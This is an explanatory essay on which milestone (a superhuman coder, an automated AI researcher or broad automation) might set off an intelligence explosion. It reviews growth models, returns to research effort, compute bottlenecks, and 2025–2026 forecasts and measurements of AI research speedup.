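# Which milestone would trigger an intelligence explosion: the superhuman coder, the automated AI researcher or broad automation?

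## The feedback loop and the three proposed triggers

An intelligence explosion is an acceleration of AI progress, driven by AI itself, that compresses years of advances into months or less. The research and engineering behind AI systems happen mostly on computers, and AI systems can do a growing share of this work. If they do enough of it, each improvement in AI speeds up the search for the next one. Computer scientists have discussed the possibility since the 1960s. It became a practical question in the 2020s, when the leading AI companies set out to automate their own research and development (R&D). Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, judge that AI systems are on track to automate most of that work within a few years. Their co-authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and the computer scientists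 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

Forecasters who take an explosion seriously still disagree about what would set it off. Most of them have one of three achievements in mind.

### The three triggers

*AI 2027*, a scenario published by the forecasting group AI Futures Project in April 2025, starts the acceleration with a **superhuman coder**. This is an AI that does all the coding in AI research as well as the best engineer, 30 times faster and in many copies. Suppose a researcher suspects that a new training method would make a chatbot better at arithmetic. The superhuman coder could write the training program, the arithmetic test and the software that runs both across thousands of chips, and finish in an hour what would take a very good engineer most of a week. The definition doesn't require it to know whether the idea was worth testing, or whether a disappointing result means that the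 idea is wrong or that the test was too small. That kind of judgment is called research taste, which is skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from their results.

An **automated AI researcher** also has research taste and does the whole job, including choosing what to study. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, bases his forecast on it in *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He describes the job as a cycle of reading the literature, thinking of questions, running experiments and interpreting the results. Told only that the chatbot is bad at arithmetic, this AI would guess the cause, test the guess, and drop it if the results didn't support it. It might be very bad at laying cable in a data centre, but Aschenbrenner argues that this would not matter because AI research needs no robots. The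 AI Futures Project calls its version, which matches the best human researchers, the superhuman AI researcher (SAR).

Economists linked to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, point to **broad automation** as the trigger, meaning AI does most paid work across the economy, beginning with work that can be done remotely. At first, such an AI could keep a firm's books, process its insurance claims and answer its phones, but not unload the delivery van or rewire the office. The feedback runs through the whole economy, because automated work raises output and the extra output pays for more chips, power and research of every kind.

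The order of events is in dispute. The AI Futures Project calls an AI that could automate all white-collar work a Top-Expert-Dominating AI. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that it would follow soon after the SAR because the automated researchers would build it. Chan and colleagues likewise think AI R&D may well be automated first, because the work is mostly digital, has many clear measures of success, and is what the companies that would automate it know best. On this view broad automation is a result of the explosion, whereas the economists see it as the cause.

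### How AI research could feed on itself

In the feedback loop, better AI systems add to a company's research effort, and the added effort produces even better AI systems.

Chan and colleagues give a rough estimate for the first half of the loop. OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day (a token is a fragment of text, usually shorter than a word). On one set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, a human working day. Dividing the two figures gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the estimate is off by a factor of ten in either direction. Frontier companies employ thousands of researchers. The calculation assumes that an AI with an expert's skill would cost about as much to run as today's models, which may be optimistic. For the second half of the loop,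 they estimate that even the current pace of efficiency gains would multiply a fully automated workforce a hundredfold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

Engineers have long used the computing power of better chips to design the next chips, and this feedback did not cause an explosion. The difference with AI would be the share of the work it does in making its successor. If AI does half of a job ten times faster and humans do the other half at the old speed, the whole job goes less than twice as fast. The human half limits the speedup until AI takes it over too, so it matters a great deal how complete the automation has to be.

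The feedback also runs faster through software than through hardware. A company can put an improved AI system to work on its own research almost at once, whereas using better chips requires factories and data centres that take years to build. Much of the literature therefore concentrates on a software intelligence explosion, which comes from better algorithms, data and code without any growth in computing hardware. Software improvements still take time. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), calls the time for one trip around the loop the generation time. It might be short for an AI that rewrites the program around itself, which supplies its tools and instructions, but it is longer for an AI that has to train a successor from scratch, since the largest training runs take three months or more.

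### From Good to Hanson

The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the argument its classic form in 1965, in a passage Aschenbrenner quotes at the start of his chapter. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than humans can, and those could design better ones still. Good concluded that "the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ever make".

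Good's argument leaves out how hard each further improvement would be. A better designer with a harder problem may make no more progress in a year than its predecessor did. A toy model from 1985 by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, which Ord retells, shows what would happen if the difficulty stayed constant. Suppose AI does all the work of making computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after it six months. The doubling times keep halving, so computing speed in the model becomes infinite by the end of year four. In reality, each doubling of chip performance has required more labour and capital than the last.

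Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, made the missing step explicit in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He defined the speed of improvement as the skilled effort going into the system divided by the system's resistance to improvement. An explosion needs the effort to grow faster than the resistance. He also described a crossover point, after which most of the effort comes from the system itself.

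A few years earlier Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, and the economist Robin Hanson had argued on a shared blog about where such a process would take place. Yudkowsky expected it to happen inside one project, where a few deep insights into how to build a mind could let a single AI rewrite itself and overtake the rest of the world in weeks or less. Hanson thought useful intelligence consists of many separate tools and pieces of knowledge, which firms develop in parallel and trade, so no single project would get far ahead of the rest of the economy. By analogy with the arrival of farming and of industry, he still thought the world economy might double every month or faster in a new era, compared with about every 15 years now. Broad automation descends from Hanson's side of that debate, while the superhuman coder and the automated AI researcher descend from Yudkowsky's, with a company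 full of AI researchers in place of the single AI that rewrites itself.

### When does progress accelerate?

Current models have the same two ingredients as Bostrom's ratio and take their form from the economics of innovation. In the version that Chan and colleagues use, software quality A grows as

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

where E is research effort. The exponent λ measures how much extra progress extra effort buys. At λ = 1, twice the effort gives twice the progress; below 1, researchers get in each other's way or duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage rate of growth, E^λ / A^β, which is effort over difficulty.

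As long as humans do the research, E depends on hiring. After full automation on fixed hardware it depends on A, because software that needs half the computing power lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. With E proportional to A, the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). It rises as software improves if λ is larger than β, or in the usual notation if **r = λ/β**, the returns to research effort, is above 1. At exactly 1 progress continues at a steady percentage rate, and below 1 it slows down. (Ord uses the letter r for a different quantity, 1 + λ − β, which passes 1 at the same point.)

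If λ is 1 and r is 1.5, then β is 2/3, and each doubling of software quality takes 2^(−1/3), or about 0.79, times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the second takes nine and a half months and the tenth takes six weeks. If r is instead 0.8, then β is 1.25 and each doubling takes about 1.19 times as long as the last, so if the first also takes 12 months, the tenth takes nearly five years. Even then, the first arrival of millions of AI researchers could produce a burst of fast progress, but it would fade.

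An r slightly above 1 would not produce an explosion either. At r = 1.05, again with λ = 1, software would have to improve by a factor of 10²¹ before progress became ten times faster, and it would very probably reach a physical limit first.

In the r = 1.5 example, the shrinking doubling times add up to less than five years, after which the equation gives infinite software quality. Nobody in the field seems to expect that. Returns must eventually fall below 1 as software nears the limits of what is computable on given hardware, and Ord shows that the infinity also disappears if the generation time cannot shrink towards zero. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, get the same result from a model with a fixed delay between an improvement and its use. Growth in both models can still outrun any exponential, so removing the infinity does not rule out an intelligence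 explosion.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson had already argued, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Chan and colleagues rely on estimates of r from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who used historical data from three subfields of AI research and found central values between 1.2 and 1.9. Averaged across the subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the last. Software improvements alone now double training efficiency roughly every four and a half months. Chan and colleagues calculate that, from this starting rate, progress would be ten times faster after about a year and a half. They assume that AI R&D is already fully automated, that r stays constant, and that no other bottleneck appears, such as a shortage of computing power for experiments.

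These estimates are less precise than their decimals suggest. The 90% intervals for two of the three subfields extend below 1, one of them down to 0.38. The average λ of 1.40 is also odd, since the standard theory caps λ at 1 because researchers who work at the same time overlap. Keeping the ratio r at 1.39 but holding λ to 1 only stretches the year and a half to almost two years. A more serious problem is that the data come from years when computing power grew very fast, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from bigger computers. That would make r too high. However, most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training run, which would make r too low. Ho and Whitfill state their conclusion in the title of their 2025 paper, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. The evidence leans towards r above 1, but a small amount of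 new data could reverse that.

The formula directly describes the automated AI researcher, because effort grows in step with software only in that case. With a superhuman coder, part of E is still human judgment, which better software does not multiply. Under broad automation, hardware grows too, and returns to all inputs together are higher than returns to research labour alone, so an r below 1 for software would not rule out an intelligence explosion.

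Researchers are split. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues polled 2,778 of them in October 2023. The median answer was an "even chance" that AI doing nearly all R&D would make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. But the median chance of AI being vastly better than humans at every profession was 10% two years after human-level AI, and 60% after thirty. The same researchers put even odds on human-level AI by 2047. *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, by the AI Futures Project, describes a more recent survey in which the median forecaster expected AI to beat humans at every cognitive task by 2030.

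## Automating the coding in AI research

*AI 2027* treats the superhuman coder (SC) as the start of a takeoff that lasts about a year. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) calculate that figure in a companion paper, *Takeoff Forecast*. They assume that the SC arrives in March 2027 and that the company gets no additional computing power for training, then estimate how long each remaining step to superintelligence would take.

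### From superhuman coder to superintelligence

Under the full definition of the superhuman coder (SC), a company must be able to use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human researchers. The agents must be, on average, 30 times faster than the company's best coder. A company with 1,000 researchers would need to be able to run 30,000 agents.

The next milestone is the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), which does all of AI research, including the coding, at the same speed and in the same numbers as the superhuman coder. The superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) follows, and its lead over the company's best researcher is twice that researcher's lead over the median one. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) has a similar lead over the best professionals at every cognitive task.

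Kokotajlo and Lifland guess how long each step would take humans without AI help, with a fixed staff and hardware. They also guess the AI R&D progress multiplier at each milestone, which is how many times faster AI software improves with AI help than without it.

| Milestone | Progress multiplier | Human-only time to the next milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC | 5 | 4 years (15% chance of no gap) | March 2027 (assumed) |
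| SAR | 25 | 19 years | July 2027 |
| SIAR | 250 | 95 years | November 2027 |
| ASI | 2,000 | | April 2028 |

Take the step from SAR to SIAR. At a constant multiplier of 25, 19 years of human work would take nine months, and at 250 it would take four weeks. The multiplier climbs from one to the other along the way. If it grows by the same percentage with each bit of progress, and x is the share of the way covered, the step takes

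∫₀¹ 19 / (25 × 10^x) dx ≈ 0.30 years.

The first half of the work takes 2.7 months and the second half takes less than one. The total agrees with the four months between the two milestones in the paper's simulation.

In total, 118 years of human work fit into 13 months. Very little of this compression comes from the superhuman coder, since the work would take almost 24 years if the multiplier stayed at 5. Most of it comes from the higher multipliers of later AIs, which have research taste as well as coding skill.

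The authors acknowledged in a disclaimer added in December 2025 that the inputs are mostly guesses. Their 80% interval for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100. For the first step, from SC to SAR, they give a 15% chance that the first SC is already a SAR or very close to one, since it is hard to predict which skills will be difficult for AI, and a 30% chance that the gap is a scientific problem that better engineering would not solve. It is much harder to grade whether a piece of research has contributed anything than to check whether a program passes its tests, so AI may need a new training method to learn research.

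### Why coding 100 times faster speeds up research only five times

Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that superhuman coders would make the coding phase of research about 100 times faster. A factor of 30 follows from the definition of a superhuman coder, and the extra copies add to it. Researchers would still have to wait for experiments to run, work out what the results mean and agree on what to try next. For the saved time alone to make research 5 times faster, coding would have to take up about 80% of research time.

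The authors expect a company to make up some of the difference by reorganising its research. At present several teams share the chips, and one team's experiments run while another team writes code. If code could be written almost instantly, the company could concentrate its chips on the most promising project. Whether that and similar changes would add up to a factor of 5 was unknown in April 2025, when no company had anything close to an SC.

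### The AI Futures Model

The arrival date of the SC came from a separate forecast, which extrapolated a measure called the time horizon. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, defines it as the length of tasks, measured by how long they take a skilled human, that an AI completes half of the time. In one version of the extrapolation, each doubling of the time horizon took 10% less time than the one before. In June 2025, the blogger titotal objected that such a curve reaches infinity in ten times the length of its first doubling, wherever it starts. If the first doubling takes five months, the horizon becomes infinite in a little over four years, whether today's AI can handle tasks of an hour or of a second. The forecasters' assumption about the shape of the curve therefore mattered more than the data.

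The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced both forecasts in December. It kept the assumption that the time horizon grows faster than exponentially, on the grounds that an AI that beats humans at tasks of every length must have an infinite horizon, but users can switch to exponential growth. It also replaced the superhuman coder (SC) with a weaker milestone, the automated coder (AC), which is reached when an AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its coding AIs.

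The model has three stages. The first ends with the automated coder (AC). In the second, AI acquires research taste, and the stage ends with the superhuman AI researcher (SAR). This stage goes faster if automated coding speeds up research a lot and if AI already has good taste when the AC arrives. The third stage begins once AI does all of AI R&D, and it is the only one the authors call the intelligence explosion.

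Even then an explosion is not certain. In the fastest runs, each doubling of AI capabilities takes less time than the last. This usually happens through a "taste-only singularity", in which better research taste is enough to keep progress accelerating without more chips or better coding. It occurs if AI's taste improves faster than new ideas get harder to find. Better coding helps less and less at this point because there isn't enough computing power to run all the experiments the AIs could write. With Eli Lifland's settings, 26% of the runs get from AC to superintelligence within a year and 43% within three years. Lifland raised these figures to 30% and 60% for his own forecast, partly because the model leaves out the automation of chip production and of the wider economy.

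In the AI Futures Project's models, automated coding speeds the arrival of an AI that can do the rest of the research, and that later AI sets off the explosion. Automated coding and the explosion would coincide only if the first AI to take over the coding already had excellent research taste, which *Takeoff Forecast* gave a 15% chance.

### The forecasts move back, then forward

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) note in *AI 2027* that 2027 was their single most likely year and that their median forecasts were later. Lifland's median for the superhuman coder was 2030.

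The December 2025 model pushed the forecast for full coding automation back by a further three to five years. With median settings, the forecast moved from 2027 or 2028 to 2032. The shift came more from a changed assumption than from new data. The authors now thought that AI that automates only part of the research would speed it up much less than they had supposed.

They soon moved the dates earlier again. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the AC moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Time horizons were doubling about every four months, rather than every five and a half as they had assumed. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an AC would need at 80% reliability from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

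In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) added two new ways of forecasting when the AC will arrive, besides using the time horizon. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which they prefer, extrapolates coding uplift, or how many times faster software engineers at AI companies work with AI than without it. All three methods gave similar dates, which is mildly reassuring, although the same people chose the parameters for all three and admit that they may have unconsciously favoured their existing views. Assuming nobody deliberately slows development down, their median dates for the AC were November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead) and January 2030 (Lifland).

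*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared events with the scenario and estimated in February that progress on quantitative measures was at about 65% of the predicted pace. By August the estimate was 70–90%. Uplift from AI, which is supposed to drive the takeoff, was much further behind. The blog Second Thoughts pointed out that in the February grading it had reached only 17% of its predicted level, and that benchmark scores and data centre construction accounted for most of the 65%. Part of the shortfall in uplift arose because Lifland and Kokotajlo had since lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began.

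### How close is AI to automating the coding?

Time horizons are the most familiar evidence, but they are a weak basis for a date because nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an AC, or whether any finite one does. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, Thomas Kwa found that changing a single parameter of the AI Futures Model, which governs whether successive doublings of the horizon get easier, can move the predicted arrival of the AC from 2028 to 2049. Horizons also depend on the choice of tasks. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that, compared with METR's tasks, horizons are around 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and inexpensive to check, and two or three times shorter on tasks picked at random from inside AI companies. Of the three groups, the randomly picked tasks are closest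 to what an AC would have to do.

Kwa's own model doesn't use time horizons and has 8 parameters instead of 33. It tracks the fraction f of AI research tasks that AI can do, and the remaining human work limits the speedup to 1/(1 − f). Kwa puts f between 25% and 50% in January 2026, which gives a speedup of 1.33 to 2, and f passes 99% in 2032 in the median run. The model has no separate stage for research taste, and AI never automates the research completely. Even so, research output in most runs is 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035, partly because computing power also grows. If the model is right, progress could speed up enormously without any single milestone triggering it.

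Uplift is a more direct measure than the time horizon, and the August update shows how much the forecast date depends on it. Kokotajlo's simple version assumes that uplift was 2 in August 2026, that the excess over 1 doubles every five months, and that an AC corresponds to an uplift of 20. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the AC arrives in May 2028. With the other numbers unchanged, a starting uplift of 4 would move the date to September 2027, and one of 1.2 would move it to May 2029.

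These alternatives reflect the available measurements, which disagree by about that much. METR has run trials in which experienced developers do some tasks with AI and others without. Early-2025 models slowed them down and newer ones speed them up, according to a progress report by METR (2026). The newer results put uplift between 1.04 and 1.2. This is probably too low, as METR (2026) explained in an update on the trial. More and more developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, so the trial lost many of the people whom AI helps most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it could not reliably time developers who had several AI agents working at once.

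Anthropic's staff surveys gave much higher figures, which rose from 1.25 to 4 in the seven months to April 2026. The two figures are hard to compare because the first is a median among heavy users of the company's coding tool and the second is a geometric mean. Staff may also overestimate how much AI helps them. METR (2026) reviewed the survey in Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that it was of little use as evidence because of its size and framing, and because people are known to have difficulty with such questions. Kokotajlo takes the rise seriously but puts current uplift at half the surveyed figure, since a constant bias would distort the trend less than the level.

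A reader of the August update raised a more basic problem. Uplift measures how fast people work with AI, while the AC is defined by what AI can do without them. An AI could make programmers 20 times faster and still get stuck every day on something only a human can fix, so a company that fired its programmers would get nothing done.

The share of code that AI writes is an even worse guide to how much human work remains, because AI can write all the code in a project whether an engineer dictates each function or leaves it to work alone for a week. The total amount of code produced is a little more informative. In a July note, METR (2026) starts from the eightfold increase in code output that Anthropic reported for the second quarter. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and can shift effort towards tasks that now take less effort, their productivity rises by a factor of about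 2.8, the square root of 8. Allowing for AI speeding up unimportant code more than important code lowers this to between 2.3 and 2.7. It would be lower still if AI code is wordier or less useful than human code. Kwa, who wrote the note, says that others at METR disagree with its conclusion.

### The November 2026 revision

METR then tried to measure the effect on AI progress itself. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on an index that combines many benchmarks were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The figure fell to 1.4 when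 other developers' models were included. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check that guess properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found informative.

Attributing four-fifths of an increase from 1 to 1.9 to AI gives an AI speedup of about 1.7. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use this number in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* and calculate that it is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of a speedup that large by November at less than 4%. The December 2025 delay was due to lower expectations of partial automation, but partial automation now seemed to be having a larger effect than even was assumed in the original scenario.

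A 1.7-fold speedup in overall progress also implies that AI helps researchers far more than a 1.7-fold speedup in coding would. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's result. Capabilities depend on training compute as well as better software, so if AI roughly doubled the pace of overall progress, it must have made software improve two to three times as fast. Software progress depends on experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, the labour must have become four to nine times faster, and Cotra raises this to about ten because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic staff informally report a speedup of about twelve, while Kwa's estimate for the spring was less than three. Either AI became much more useful to researchers within a few months, or something else explains part of the acceleration. Tadepalli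 (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, suspects that part of it came from growth in the computing power available for experiments.

All the forecasters at the AI Futures Project now expect the SAR in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development. They put the chance of an AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35–65%. An AI that can do the whole research job can also do the coding, so the new forecast implies the AC will arrive in 2027 at the latest, more than two years before Lifland's August median. One of their methods, extrapolating the labour uplift that staff report, instead puts the SAR in mid-2028, while their main model, restricted to runs that match a 1.7x speedup, gives a median of February 2027.

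In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) takes METR's result as strong evidence that AI will soon automate all of AI R&D, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating on fixed hardware. Extra research labour has already roughly doubled the pace of progress without running short of computing power, which is evidence against the view that experiments were already the bottleneck. Computing power could still run short once there is much more labour, which would need more experiments.

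## Automating the whole job of an AI researcher

Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 forecast requires AI to automate only the job of an AI researcher. He thinks this job is less mysterious than outsiders suppose. For example, one of the past decade's big advances was adding a layer's input back to its output, and another came from fixing a bug in earlier work on how to scale models up. He expected AI to match the best human researchers by the end of 2027.

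### A million times the effort for ten times the pace

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner forecasts tens of millions of AI chips by 2027. If a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute, those chips could run the equivalent of 100 million researchers, soon at ten times human speed or more. A leading company had a few hundred researchers in 2024, so research effort would grow roughly a millionfold. He assumes this would make progress only ten times faster. Algorithms were getting about three times more efficient each year, which compounds to a factor of roughly 100,000 over a decade, and he expects automated researchers to make that decade of progress in a year or less.

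The size of the workforce is the least doubtful part of the argument. At 100 tokens a minute each, OpenAI's 10 trillion tokens a day would support about 70 million researchers thinking round the clock, and the more cautious estimate of 20 million from Chan and colleagues would also be enough. For a millionfold increase in effort to make research ten times faster, each tenfold increase only has to make it about 1.5 times faster.

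Ideas also get harder to find. Aschenbrenner replies that algorithms became about 100 times more efficient in four years while a leading company's research effort grew perhaps tenfold, an r of 2. He adds that the jump in effort would be so large that r would hardly matter at first. The growth formula from the economics of innovation supports this. Even with an r of only 0.8, a one-off millionfold increase in effort would make software about 60,000 times better before growth fell back to its old rate, provided nothing else ran short.

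Aschenbrenner accepts that human researchers would set the pace until AI does nearly the whole job, so he expects a gradual start. He forecasts that in 2026 or 2027, AI engineers with blind spots will make work 1.5 to 2 times faster. A year later, AI will do more than 90% of the research job and progress will triple, reaching the tenfold pace in 2028 or 2029. The 1.7-fold speedup implied by METR's October 2026 assessment of Anthropic fits the start of this schedule well. It is weaker evidence for the later steps, which depend on the parts of the job that are hardest for AI.

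### Do experiments set the pace?

Automated researchers would have no more chips for testing their ideas than human researchers have. Aschenbrenner considers this shortage of compute for experiments the most important obstacle to his forecast, and he credits his friend James Bradbury with the best version of the objection he has heard. Tens of thousands of academics work on machine learning, yet perhaps a thousand people at AI companies produce most of the progress at the frontier. Bradbury argues that this is because the academics don't have the chips.

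Aschenbrenner answers that most academics were not working on language models and didn't know what the companies had already learned. He also mentions a rumour that Google DeepMind had far more experiment compute than OpenAI, without pulling far ahead. These replies are reasonable, but they don't measure how much compute matters.

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who favour broad automation as the trigger, put a number on the objection. They use the elasticity of substitution, which describes how easily one input can replace another, and borrow a value of 0.7 from studies of manufacturing. If labour L and experiment compute C have equal weights, research output is

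(½ · C^ρ + ½ · L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

and σ is the elasticity. At σ = 0.7, ρ is about −0.43. As L grows without limit, L^ρ shrinks to nothing, and output can rise only to 2^2.33, or about 5 times its starting level. At σ = 1 the formula becomes the square root of C times L, so a million times more labour gives 1,000 times the output.

| Elasticity | Output with a million times the labour | Output with unlimited labour |
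|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.7 | 5 times | 5 times |
| 0.8 | 14 times | 16 times |
| 0.9 | 88 times | 512 times |
| 1 | 1,000 times | no ceiling |

Aschenbrenner's tenfold speedup requires an elasticity of about 0.77. A figure from manufacturing can't establish whether the elasticity for AI research is 0.7 or 0.77, since there is no particular reason why chips and researchers should replace each other exactly as easily as machines and factory workers do. The ceiling on the speedup also depends on the weights: at an elasticity of 0.7, it would be 13 rather than 5 if compute had a weight of one third instead of one half.

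Most of Aschenbrenner's replies are about getting more out of each chip. Researchers can test many ideas on small models and extrapolate. The original Transformer, the design behind today's language models, trained on eight chips for a few days. Colleagues at AI companies told him that avoiding bugs and running only the most informative experiments would cut the compute needed for most projects by a factor of 3 to 10. He also describes an intern whose proposed experiments kept being turned down because the supervisor could already predict the results. In the formula, savings like these act as an increase in C and raise the ceiling in proportion. Erdil and Barnett's fivefold limit would rise to between 15-fold and 50-fold, enough for Aschenbrenner's forecast even at their elasticity. But a superhuman coder could deliver only the part of that saving that comes from avoiding bugs, because choosing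 informative experiments takes research taste.

His reply that every tenfold gain in efficiency lets the same chips run ten times as many experiments is more doubtful. It holds if the experiments can stay the same size. But if researchers learn something useful only from models close to the frontier, the experiments have to grow as the frontier advances. After a tenfold gain in efficiency, a given experiment needs a tenth of the compute, but the company also needs experiments ten times bigger, so it can't run any more of them than before.

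In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution for AI research itself. Their results range from almost no substitution to easy substitution. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data rule out a software intelligence explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody outside the companies knows whether they must, though researchers can already extrapolate from very small models in some cases. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed, which seems right.

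In August 2026, new security restrictions at OpenAI cut the chips allocated to training experiments on its Astra model by 59% in a week, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026). Researchers moved other models' experiments onto the free chips, which made up for about 85% of the drop. They evidently had more experiments worth running than chips to run them on. The episode doesn't show how much their progress would have slowed with fewer chips.

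Aschenbrenner considers long training runs a smaller problem, because a company could do only one or two big runs during the explosion, or give up a factor of 10 of its 100,000-fold efficiency gain to finish a run in days instead of months. Data may be a smaller problem in AI research than elsewhere, since AI agents can test a change, see whether it worked and learn from the result.

### Why more copies cannot replace a missing skill

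Forethought's work on software explosions, including Eth and Davidson's estimate that r lies between 1 and 4, starts from the moment when AI can do all of the research. It also treats research effort as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers are worth as much as one brilliant one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that no number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Aschenbrenner's argument assumes that each of his 100 million researchers is as good as Radford, and it would fail if they were only students who could program.

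Tadepalli's model divides research into many tasks, some of which only humans can do. Capability is the share α of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work each chip does on them. With unlimited copies of the AI, research output can reach at most

(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

times what the human researchers would produce alone. Here σ is the elasticity between tasks, for which Tadepalli uses 0.61. If AI can do half of the tasks, extra copies can raise output about sixfold at most. If it can do 90%, the limit is about 370-fold. At an elasticity of zero, the formula reduces to Kwa's 1/(1 − f), and the limits are only 2 and 10. Adding copies brings output closer to the ceiling, and only new skills can raise it.

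New skills alone are not enough either, because an AI that learns more tasks without becoming more efficient has to spread the same chips over more work. A software intelligence explosion therefore needs both capability and efficiency to improve faster than ideas get harder to find. Tadepalli measures each with a ratio like r, and both ratios must exceed 1. His central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, and both exceed 1 in 49% of his simulations. He warns against reading that as the probability of an explosion, because the inputs are too uncertain and the model leaves out experiment compute.

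Efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations, so by this calculation a shortage of copies is a bigger threat to the explosion than a missing skill. I don't put much weight on that ranking.

In the model, a task's difficulty depends only on how long it takes a human, so choosing a research direction, which may take an afternoon, counts as easier than a month of routine programming. If research taste is hard for reasons other than the time it takes, capability will improve more slowly than the estimate of 3.45 implies.

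The efficiency estimate is also shaky, for a different reason. Tadepalli estimates that AI becomes about 2.5 times more efficient each year, while the companies' research staff grows 2.4 times. Chan and colleagues start from a doubling of efficiency every four and a half months, or more than sixfold a year. Using their rate in Tadepalli's formula would raise the ratio from 1.07 to about 2.1, but their rate is for training models and his formula needs the rate for running them. In his model, AI takes over an ever larger share of the tasks but never all of them, and progress can accelerate without limit while humans still do a little of the work. If that is right, how fast the human share shrinks matters more than when it reaches zero.

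### How much of the job can AI do?

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set deadlines of September 2026 for an AI research intern and March 2028 for a full AI researcher, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had met the first deadline. Its intern can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work.

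That ratio measures how much work people hand to agents, and most of it is not the work that separates a researcher from a coder. Agents write code, give technical help and monitor training runs, but high-level planning is a minimal share of their output. Humans also had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

Agents have since become more independent. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives figures from OpenAI's November report. In October, agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. Researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so better AI may not explain all of the rise. Success rates varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing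 the code that runs finished models.

In a survey in the same report, the median researcher would give up 40% of the team's headcount to keep the agents. This implies that 60 people with agents do roughly as much as 100 without them, an uplift in research labour of about 1.7 times. Cotra's calculation for Anthropic gave about ten times, which would justify giving up 90% of the team. The gap is wide enough to cast some doubt on the higher figure, although the companies differ and people may dislike trading away colleagues even hypothetically. Researchers would give up only 30% of their compute to keep the agents, which suggests that they already find chips somewhat harder to spare than colleagues.

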